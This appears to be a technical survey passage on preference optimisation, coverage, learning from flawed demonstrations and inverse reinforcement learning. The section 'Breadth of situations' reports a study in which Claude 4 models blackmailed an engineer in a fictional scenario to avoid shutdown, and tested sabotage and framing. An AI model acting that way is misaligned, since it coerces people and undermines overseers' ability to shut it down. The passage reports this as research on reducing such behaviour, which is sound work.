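The gap remained, so some condition of the theorem must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues think that coverage contributes but can't be the whole explanation. Adding an on-policy KL penalty to DPO, as Song and colleagues did, doesn't close the gap completely. SimPO does well without explicitly penalizing the model for leaving the reference policy. In Swamy and colleagues' own runs, the online and offline methods used the same form of penalty.

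Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training raised the win rates by only about half a point. In another test, they replaced the human comparisons, which include summaries from many different models, with pairs that the starting model wrote and GPT-4o judged. Offline DPO then reached 56.8%, and a further online round raised that to 65.2%. The gap should have been narrower if reward models did better because they make better use of varied data.

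Their preferred explanation is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If a simple rule can tell good summaries from bad ones, a network can learn that rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO has to learn to write good summaries directly from the comparisons and search a much larger set of policies.

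Several results support this. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as ones of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Separate reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did.

The explanation also predicts that the online advantage disappears when checking a summary is no easier than writing one, and the later version of the paper tests this in two ways. When the models had to write two-word summaries, offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further online round raised that only to 23.2%. The other test scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a hidden human summary they reproduce in the right order. Anyone who could compute that score would already have the hidden summary and could copy it. Online training did not improve this score, which was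 0.352 compared with 0.354 for offline DPO.

The coverage account also predicts the result of the two-word test, because there are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. The ROUGE-L test is more informative because it changed only the scoring and kept the summaries at full length. It shows that on-policy samples are of little use unless the judge has learned something that the policy hasn't.

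The two accounts apply to different situations. If people or a stronger model judge the new responses, every round adds information, and better coverage makes that information more useful. If a reward model trained on the old comparisons judges them, the gain has to come from better use of the information already in those comparisons.

### Answers the model never writes

Under either account, on-policy comparisons can only rank what the model has already written, whereas in DAgger an expert supplies the right action in the states the learner reaches. If a model solves a certain problem once in a million attempts, a judge will see a correct solution in about one pair in 500,000. In the rest, the judge can only choose between two wrong answers.

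*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) expresses this through the concentrability coefficient of the best policy, with the starting model's own responses as the data. This coefficient, $C_{\text{cov}}$, is roughly the number of responses the starting model has to generate before a good one turns up by chance. In the worst case, ordinary online DPO needs at least about that many judgements, because it has no mechanism for seeking out unfamiliar responses.

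One remedy is an *exploration bonus*. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a term to the DPO objective that rewards the model for trying responses whose value is still uncertain. With $d$ features, the number of judgements needed to reach a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ then grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, whatever the starting model's coverage. For 10 features and a shortfall of 0.1, that is about 10,000 judgements, ignoring constants, even if the starting model produces a good response only once in a million tries. In a preliminary test on a Llama 3 8B model, the method (XPO) did better on chat benchmarks than the same training without the bonus, and about as well as a model trained on four times as much data.

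The bonus reduces the number of judgements but not necessarily the computation. Nobody knows whether a computer can always minimise the XPO objective in a reasonable time, even for simple policies like those in the coverage improvement theorem. Foster and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, any method that accesses the model by sampling from it must draw about $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples. A method may need only a few thousand judgements to learn to solve the one-in-a-million problem, but it still has to generate about a million attempts.

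Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to both limits. It draws extra samples from the starting model to narrow the search before collecting judgements. They prove that changing only the training objective can't achieve this in a reasonable time if the learner explores only with the policies it trains.

Working step by step can reduce the computation much further. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will write a fully correct solution about once in a million attempts. If it can return to a partial solution and learn which continuations are promising, it needs only about two attempts per step. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind under extra assumptions about how the value of a partial solution depends on its features.

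The choice of starting model therefore matters, because post-training depends on that model giving some probability to good responses. Developers usually measure pre-training by cross-entropy, the average error in predicting the next token, but *The Coverage Principle* shows that this can be a poor guide to later performance. A model that finds a good answer once in 100 attempts has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100 tries, while a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 1% chance, even if its cross-entropy is lower. Next-token training tends to improve coverage, and coverage carries over to new data faster than cross-entropy does. The paper also proposes ways to choose among saved versions of a model that take coverage into account.

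### When a good policy also has good coverage

*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a KL penalty links a data source's coverage to its optimality.

Let $J_\beta(\pi)$ be a policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty, let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises it, and suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Huang and colleagues measure how well a policy $\pi$ covers $\pi^*$ by the average of $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$ over the responses that $\pi^*$ writes. A value of 1 is perfect. They show that

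$$\text{Cov}(\pi^*\mid\pi) \;\le\; 1 + \kappa\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(z-1)^2}{z-1-\log z},\quad z=e^{2R/\beta}$$

The closer a policy comes to the best penalised value, the better it has to cover the best policy.

The formula for $\pi^*$ helps explain why. Under a KL penalty, a policy's shortfall equals exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$, so a policy with a small shortfall must assign nearly the same probabilities as $\pi^*$. Write $t$ for the ratio $\pi^*/\pi$ on a given response. Over responses sampled from $\pi$, the KL divergence is the mean of $t-1-\log t$, and the coverage coefficient is one plus the mean of $(t-1)^2$. Both $t-1-\log t$ and $(t-1)^2$ are zero when $t=1$ and grow as $t$ moves away from it. As long as $t$ never exceeds $z$, $(t-1)^2$ is at most $\kappa$ times $t-1-\log t$, which gives the bound.

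The penalty also sets the limit on $t$, because it lets a developer rule out in advance any policy whose probabilities differ from the reference probabilities by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$.

Without a penalty, a policy can be close to optimal and still lack coverage. If one action has a reward of 1 and another has 0.98, a policy that always takes the second loses only 0.02 but has no coverage of the first. A penalty greatly lowers this score because the policy never gives responses that the reference policy would still write. Coverage therefore follows from a high score on the penalised objective, rather than from a high average reward. A model that always gives the same excellent answer, and never any of the equally good alternatives, falls short on that objective.

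How much the bound guarantees depends on $\beta$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a shortfall of 0.01, it gives:

| $\beta$ | Coverage coefficient is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 49 million |

Using a better policy to write the responses also improves coverage when the penalty is strong, but not necessarily at the weak penalties common in practice.

This may partly explain why responses from a much better policy failed in the experiments by Tang and colleagues. That policy had a high win rate, but the bound would help only if the policy also came close to the best penalised value. The setup also differed from the theoretical algorithm of Huang and colleagues, in which a chosen policy writes one response in each pair and the reference policy writes the other, so every comparison links the improved responses to the starting model. Tang and colleagues likewise found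 that taking one response from the starting model helped.

Huang and colleagues use the bound to decide which model should write the responses, given several imperfect reward models. Each reward model implies a policy, and the policy with the highest estimated value also has the best guaranteed coverage. The practical version of their method estimates win rates instead of values because win rates are easier to measure. It collects responses from the candidate that most often beats the model being trained, and returns to that model's own responses once no other candidate does better.

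## Quality, mistakes and variety in language-model training data

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how good the models that write responses for preference training need to be. Both applied DPO to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released language model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training.

### Preference pairs from weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a pair of responses can improve a model even if both are worse than what the model already writes, as long as one is better than the other. They first tested this on the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.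 Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1. Training on a comparison can therefore push a model well past both responses, but the comparison doesn't specify how far the model should go.

A more realistic test used the Tülu 3 preference data. Its developers had collected responses to 271,000 prompts from strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge. Instead, one small model wrote every preferred response and an even smaller one wrote every rejected response. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

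| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | mostly much stronger models | 63.0 |

Qwen 3B, the best of these small models, scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu may have learned some mathematics by imitating a stronger model. The smallest pair gives cleaner evidence because Qwen 1.5B is weaker than Tülu on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic problems, where it scores 66.2 and Tülu scores 76.0. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen 1.5B's responses to Qwen 0.5B's still raised Tülu's score to 79.8.

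Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for a simple linear classifier. A student classifier learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a less accurate teacher. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on $\alpha$, the cosine of its angle to the correct direction. On average, training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Training starts by improving the student if

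$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle$$

where the subscripts $0$, $c$ and $r$ stand for the student, the preferred teacher and the rejected teacher, and $e$ is the part of each direction that is perpendicular to the correct one, in other words its error. The left side is positive whenever the preferred teacher is more accurate. The right side is usually close to zero, because unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. For a student that is 80% accurate and randomly drawn teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

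This result requires the errors to be unrelated. If the preferred teacher errs in exactly the same direction as the student and the rejected teacher errs in a perpendicular one, then at those accuracies the left side is about 0.10 and the right side about 0.38, so training makes the student worse even though the better teacher's labels were always preferred.

### Does the preferred response set a ceiling?

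Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the quality of the preferred response matters most. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained Tülu on different pairings. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, after training on about 42,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Tülu's win rate before this training was 12.7%.

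| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the preferred response from low to best quality added nearly 11 points, while changing the rejected one shifted the result by at most 3. In a further experiment, better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap stayed about the same. Widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses were identical.

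Much of this agrees with the results from weak pairs, where even the low-over-worst pairs doubled Tülu's win rate. Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, and Tülu's score rose with the quality gap only until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. The quality of the preferred responses mattered too, but mainly up to the level of the model being trained.

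Above that level, Geng and colleagues saw little further gain in their 11-benchmark average, whereas Pan and colleagues saw steady gains on AlpacaEval. The choice of test probably explains part of this difference. In Pan and colleagues' results, moving from low-quality to the best preferred responses raised the GSM8K score only from 79.3 to 80.4. A developer has more reason to pay for excellent preferred responses to make a chat model more appealing than to improve its arithmetic.

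Pan and colleagues also suggest that DPO can't be expected to produce responses much better than the preferred ones. Their own formula doesn't support this in general. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

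Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and that 30% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones are correct. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses would pull the model down towards 30%. The formula instead multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $1.71^{1/\beta}$, where $1.71 = (0.3/0.2)/(0.7/0.8)$. The model ends up correct 63% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.5% with $\beta = 0.1$. The same exponent amplifies any other difference between the two sets, such as length, so a preference for three headings over two can lead to 81 headings.

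If the rejected responses come from the model itself, the preferred responses limit how good the model can become. With $\beta = 1$ and $\pi_l = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the model learns to write exactly like the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues tested a similar setup, with fixed preferred responses and rejected ones from the current model. Its win rate was 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. Weak preferred responses are therefore useful only when paired with even weaker rejected ones.

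Training on excellent responses can also make a model worse. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on pairs of responses, one from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version, and its performance fell. Training lowered the probability of both responses in each pair, and the researchers suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good answers because they were labeled as rejected.

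### Mistakes with and without corrections

A demonstration isn't paired with a rejected alternative, so a model that imitates a flawed demonstration may copy the flaw. The harm depends on what follows the mistake. In the algebra solution with a sign error in its third line, the demonstrator might point out the error in the fourth line and go back, or continue from the wrong equation. Both versions cover the state that contains the error, but only the first includes a good action in that state, as premise (2) requires.

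*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained models on the first kind of record. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 74, 24, 36 and 44 can reach 18 with (74 + 24) − (36 + 44). The researchers wrote 12 simple search programs and recorded everything the programs tried, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions. They trained one small language model from scratch on 500,000 of these searches, and another on the shortest clean solutions to the same problems.

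Only 57% of the recorded searches reached the target, so the model trained on them had 285,000 correct solutions to learn from, while the second model had 500,000. Yet the search-trained model solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for the second. It learned to produce wrong moves as well as corrections, unlike the car in Codevilla and colleagues' work, which was trained on a driver's corrections but not on the disturbances that made them necessary. The wrong moves did little damage because the model also learned to check each result and go back.

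Part of the searching model's advantage comes from having more than one try. A search counted as correct if the solution appeared anywhere in it, while the other model had been trained to write a single path. But a model can use extra tries only if it has learned how to search, and it doesn't learn that from clean solutions. Gandhi and colleagues then trained the searching model further on its own successes, and it solved about 4% of a set of hard problems that none of the 12 programs had solved.

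Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, studied uncorrected mistakes. They had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write step-by-step solutions and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They fine-tuned smaller models on each set and on human-written solutions. The figures are the highest accuracy reached during training, in percent.

| Test and model | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answers | Model solutions, right answers |
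|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Python programming, Llama 8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| Countdown, Gemma 2B | none available | 16 | 36 |

Training on model-written solutions with wrong answers gives better results than training on correct human-written ones in every row where both exist. Chandra and colleagues say this is because the model-written text is closer to what the smaller models would write, and because a solution with a wrong answer may still contain mostly sound steps. They read ten solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with right answers, four of which were fundamentally flawed and had reached the answer by luck.

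To test the first explanation, they had the large model reword the human solutions without changing the content. This raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on MATH from 30% to 37%, higher than with any other dataset. But the rewording barely changed how predictable the text was to the model (perplexity fell from 4.00 to 3.87), so closeness to the model's own writing may not fully explain the gain.

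The comparison with human solutions varies both author and correctness. The last two columns keep the author the same, and there training on right answers gives better results than training on wrong ones, except on GSM8K, where each set had only 594 examples. The difference is largest on Countdown, where one wrong step usually ruins the solution.

Errors are clearly harmful once they make up most of the reasoning. The researchers asked the large model for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that had right answers. Gemma 2B scored 12% on MATH before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored 23% with none of the flawed solutions in the data, 18% when they made up a quarter of it, 14% at half and 8% when they made up all of it. The final answer is therefore a poor guide to whether a demonstration is worth keeping, and a developer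 who can check individual steps could keep much of the data that filtering by answers discards.

### Using an agent's own wrong actions

An agent can also learn from its mistakes without ever training on them as actions to copy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, used a language model's own wrong actions in shopping on a website, planning trips and six other kinds of task. Their method begins with an expert's demonstrations:

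1. In each state the expert visited, have the model propose a few other actions.
2. Carry out each one and record what happens, such as an error message or the wrong product page.
3. Train the model either to predict these results or to explain, from the results, why the expert's action was better.
4. Train it to take the expert's actions.

No rewards are involved. The first choice in step 3 resembles MILO, which also learned from a poor policy's actions how the world responds. The table shows success rates in percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

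| Task | Imitation only | Predicting results | Explaining the expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Household tasks in a text game | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments in a text game | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |

On the shopping task, an eighth of the demonstrations plus the model's own attempts worked better than imitation with all of them.

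The observed results of alternative actions are essential. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's shopping choices without trying any alternatives, training on them lowered success from 47.3% to 25.0%, probably because some were invented. DPO training on preference pairs made from the attempted alternatives, with the expert's action preferred, reached 53.1% before it collapsed.

The method still depends on the expert being right. When each state had many alternatives, explanations became less useful because some alternatives would also have succeeded, so there was no real reason to prefer the expert's action. The attempts also start from states the expert visited, so they cover states one step off the expert's path but not those an agent reaches after several mistakes in a row.

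### How a copy can outperform everyone it copies

Imitation can correct some mistakes without rewards, comparisons or expert labels. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in records of online chess games. One model learned only from games between players rated up to 1000, and another only from games between players rated up to 1300. Both played at a rating of about 1500.

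They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as the players did, so its average result matches theirs and can't exceed the best player's. Near zero, it always picks the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

Suppose three players each find the best move 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

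$$0.7^3 + 3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If three players each independently choose the right move 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, and with more such players the figure approaches 100%. But if all three miss the same 30% of positions, the vote is right only 70% of the time, and adding players who miss those same positions doesn't help. Voting can also do worse than a single player. In positions where each player independently has only a 40% chance of being right, and those who are wrong all choose the same tempting move, a majority of three is right just 35.2% of the time.

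Combining players' choices can help even more when the players have different strengths. Suppose each of three players is perfect in a different phase of the game and picks at random among ten moves in the other two. Each finds the best move 40% of the time overall. In every phase, though, the best move gets 40% of their combined choices and each wrong move gets under 7%, so a model that picks the most common move is always right. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats cancelling errors and selecting skills as separate ways to surpass one's sources, and adds a third, generalising beyond what the sources could do. In its experiments with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the data helped.

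A third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to less variety in its data. So hiring ten demonstrators with different backgrounds may be more useful than hiring ten with the same training, even if the diverse group is slightly less skilled, because its members' mistakes are less likely to coincide.

This kind of variety differs from state coverage because the players have to face the same or similar enough positions for their choices to count as votes. Nearly all chess games are unique after about 15 moves, so the models must have generalised between similar positions.

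### The best start for reinforcement learning

Developers commonly choose fine-tuning data by how well the model scores straight afterwards, before any reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) argues that gains in this score may not carry over to the final model. It considers both cases where developers vary the number of distinct examples, the learning rate or the number of passes through similar data, and cases where they compare different datasets under the same training procedure.

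A difference in coverage could cause this. Suppose model A always solves the same 60 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem 40% of the time. A scores 60% and B scores 40%. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that turn out to be correct, and over repeated attempts B will produce correct answers to all 100 problems. A can't improve on the 40 it never solves unless learning on the other 60 happens to help. Fine-tuning many times on one polished solution per problem may make a model more like A. Measuring success over many attempts, as well as on a single attempt, would reveal the difference.

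Still, the model that performs better after fine-tuning is often the better starting point for reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on their agents, those that had learned from their own wrong actions started and finished ahead on three tasks compared with those trained only to imitate, and the gap widened on the household tasks. A model that had skipped supervised training did worst.

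### Breadth of situations

All of these experiments tested models on tasks much like the ones in their training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied situations less like the training data. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the scenario the model was acting on its own with software tools. The researchers concluded that the safety training had not covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including stories about dangerous AI.

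To fill the gap directly, they generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on these test-like cases did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct.

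A very different dataset did improve them. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model answers carefully. The model never faces a dilemma of its own or uses tools. About 3 million tokens of this advice matched the best result from 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model trained on it did better on the audits.

The advice data covered none of the states in the test. But if the reasons for acting well are much the same in both settings, the data did cover what the model needed to learn. Similarly, Song and colleagues found that preference data can cover the relevant features of a response without containing the response itself.

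However, breadth alone wasn't enough. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The dataset therefore combined unfamiliar situations with unusually good demonstrations, and the experiment doesn't support giving up one to get more of the other.

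The researchers found a similar benefit from documents about those principles combined with fictional stories of AIs behaving well. In one test, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

Another experiment isolated the effect of variety better. The researchers took existing reinforcement learning exercises in which users make harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. Performance on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests then improved noticeably faster during training, though the difference was small.

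## When the feedback itself is wrong

Broad data help only if the learner can tell good recorded actions from bad ones, which is premise (3) of the case for coverage. That premise is weakest when the information about quality comes from people who share a misconception.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons of the same two answers, one of which is better. In the first case, every annotator recognises the better answer but clicks the wrong button 30% of the time. In the second, nobody misclicks, but 60% of the annotators prefer the worse answer, perhaps because it is longer. The table gives the chance that most of the labels favour the better answer in each case.

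| Comparisons | 30% random misclicks | 60% prefer the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | less than one in a billion |

The second office still has a one in four chance of being right by luck with 11 comparisons, but almost no chance with 1,000. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to 600 votes against 400 puts the worse answer 0.41 points ahead, with a margin of error of 0.13. Ten thousand comparisons would narrow that margin to 0.04 around the same wrong value. Pessimism doesn't help either, because both answers have plenty of records.

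Random misclicks at a rate of 30% shrink any real difference in preferences to 40% of its size, so detecting a narrow lead takes about six times as many comparisons. A developer can compensate by buying more comparisons.

Changing which answers are compared can sometimes correct a bias that annotators share. If they favour longer answers, pairs of equal length remove that bias from their choices. *Data for IRL*, a forum post about the data needed to infer human values, gives the example of someone who takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut. A learner that assumes they knew about it will conclude that something about the long route appeals to them. Trips made after the person learns of the shortcut would correct this, but more trips by people who don't know about it would not, however many there were. Variety helps here only if it includes a situation in which the mistake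 and the preference lead to different choices.

### Mistakes that reveal preferences

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain people's behaviour. Perfect behaviour can be poor evidence of that reward, because someone who always chooses tea over coffee may like it slightly more or far more. If the same person errs in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes, they will choose tea 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher than coffee's and 52% of the time when it is a tenth of a point higher, so the frequency of their mistakes shows the size of the preference.

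Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that, in some problems with one state and two actions, a rational person's choices give no information about which of many possible rewards is the true one, while the choice probabilities of a person who errs at random identify it exactly.

They also simulated people with systematic flaws, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random environments with 64 possible rewards, nearly every flaw helped at some setting, given enough data. A learner that knew about the flaw then identified the reward better than it could from a rational person. The exception was a bias in how people weigh gains and losses.

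In a simulated driving task, drivers differed in how much they cared about speed. Those who planned seven steps ahead all merged into the next lane in much the same way. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The worse driving was therefore more informative about what the driver wanted. With four possible rewards, the learner typically gave the true one a probability of 25% after watching the far-sighted drivers, no better than guessing, and about 50% after watching the most short-sighted ones.

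The benefit depends on the learner having the right model of the flaw. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, a learner that treated systematically flawed people as merely noisy often did worse than if it had ignored their demonstrations. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning range. A learner that assumes random noise will infer that the larger reward isn't much better. A learner given the type of flaw but not its exact strength often did better than one that assumed noise. All these people were simulated, though, and the researchers supplied the learner's information about their flaws. A log of drivers who take bends too fast, by contrast, doesn't show whether they misjudge the bends or enjoy the speed.

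Early mistakes by somebody who is still learning can also be revealing. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, consider a demonstrator who starts out not knowing which of several options is best. An observer sees the choices but not the rewards. Suppose the demonstrator tries two options alternately and drops one as soon as its average reward trails by more than

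$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln T}{t}}$$

where $t$ is the number of times they have tried each option and $T$ is the total number of choices they will make. With $T = 10{,}000$, dropping an option after 300 tries means it trailed by about 0.5. Dropping it after 1,200 tries means it trailed by about 0.25. A demonstrator who had known the best option from the start would have revealed neither figure.

Guo and colleagues prove that the observer's error can't generally shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the demonstrator tried the inferior option. Better estimates therefore require a demonstrator who tries the inferior option more often. They also give estimators that achieve this rate for two standard learning rules.

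The observer has to know which rule the demonstrator follows, and the rule has to respond to the rewards. A demonstrator who chooses at random for a fixed period and then settles on the option that looked best will do well in the end, but the observer learns only which option that was. Even when the rule does respond to the rewards, an estimate based only on how often the demonstrator chose each option, without the details of the rule, doesn't become accurate as the observer sees more choices.

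### Teaching is different from performing

A skilled demonstrator may also have reason to perform below their best. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1.

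Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that staples are slightly better. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, probably well below, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they get 1.00, but the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own output is worth 0.02 less, and the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

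Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, and the mixed choice is worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). An expert acting alone would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The expert's demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The robot learned the rewards more accurately from an instructive demonstration that also visited other good areas. The demonstrator was an algorithm that knew how the robot would interpret each path.

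The argument assumes that the person and the robot understand each other's strategy. Suppose someone who strongly prefers staples ($\theta = 0.1$) makes one of each to show the robot both products. The robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, when 90 staples would have been worth 81. Real people may also find it hard to teach this way. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that doing a complicated task nearly optimally could be easier than working out which demonstration would teach the robot most.

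### Inferring a goal from ranked attempts

Ranking demonstrations requires much less knowledge of how people err. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that can learn from a set of poor attempts if somebody puts them in order. It trains a network to score individual states so that better attempts get higher total scores. For attempts $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, with $\tau_j$ the better one, training maximises

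$$\log\frac{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)}+e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}}$$

where $\hat r(s)$ is the score of state $s$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to totals. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy with the highest total, which may be well above that of any demonstration. If long stretches of road without a collision are what separate the good attempts from the bad, the policy can aim for stretches longer than any driver managed.

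The demonstrations in the main tests came from 12 stages of a partly trained game-playing agent. T-REX beat the best of them in seven of eight Atari games. These are some of the scores, each from the best of three training runs:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

In Pong, the reward T-REX learned was higher for long games without a clear winner. In Hero, the most complex game, the learned reward extrapolated so badly that the policy never scored. A reward that fits the ranking can still be wrong outside the ranked demonstrations, which makes T-REX vulnerable to over-optimisation.

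T-REX tolerated random ranking errors reasonably well, handling errors in up to about 15% of pairs on a simulated hopping robot. When paid online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, their rankings matched the true order in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. It also did fairly well on simulated robots when the rankings were based on the assumption that an improving learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones.

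Variety in quality is essential. If every attempt is equally good, a network that gives every state a score of zero fits the data perfectly. A developer who has only similar demonstrations can create the variety with D-REX, a method that Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) describe in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*:

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone several times, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones.
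3. Rank the runs by how much noise they contain, with the least noisy first.
4. Use T-REX to infer a reward from this ranking, then train a policy on it.

D-REX outperformed the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again based on the best of three training runs. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

A theorem in the same paper guarantees an improvement only if the demonstrator's shortfall exceeds the errors the method introduces. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward estimate off by up to 0.001 per state adds 0.2 to those errors. So the condition is easier to meet with a poor demonstrator than with a nearly perfect one, as long as the reward estimate is equally accurate.

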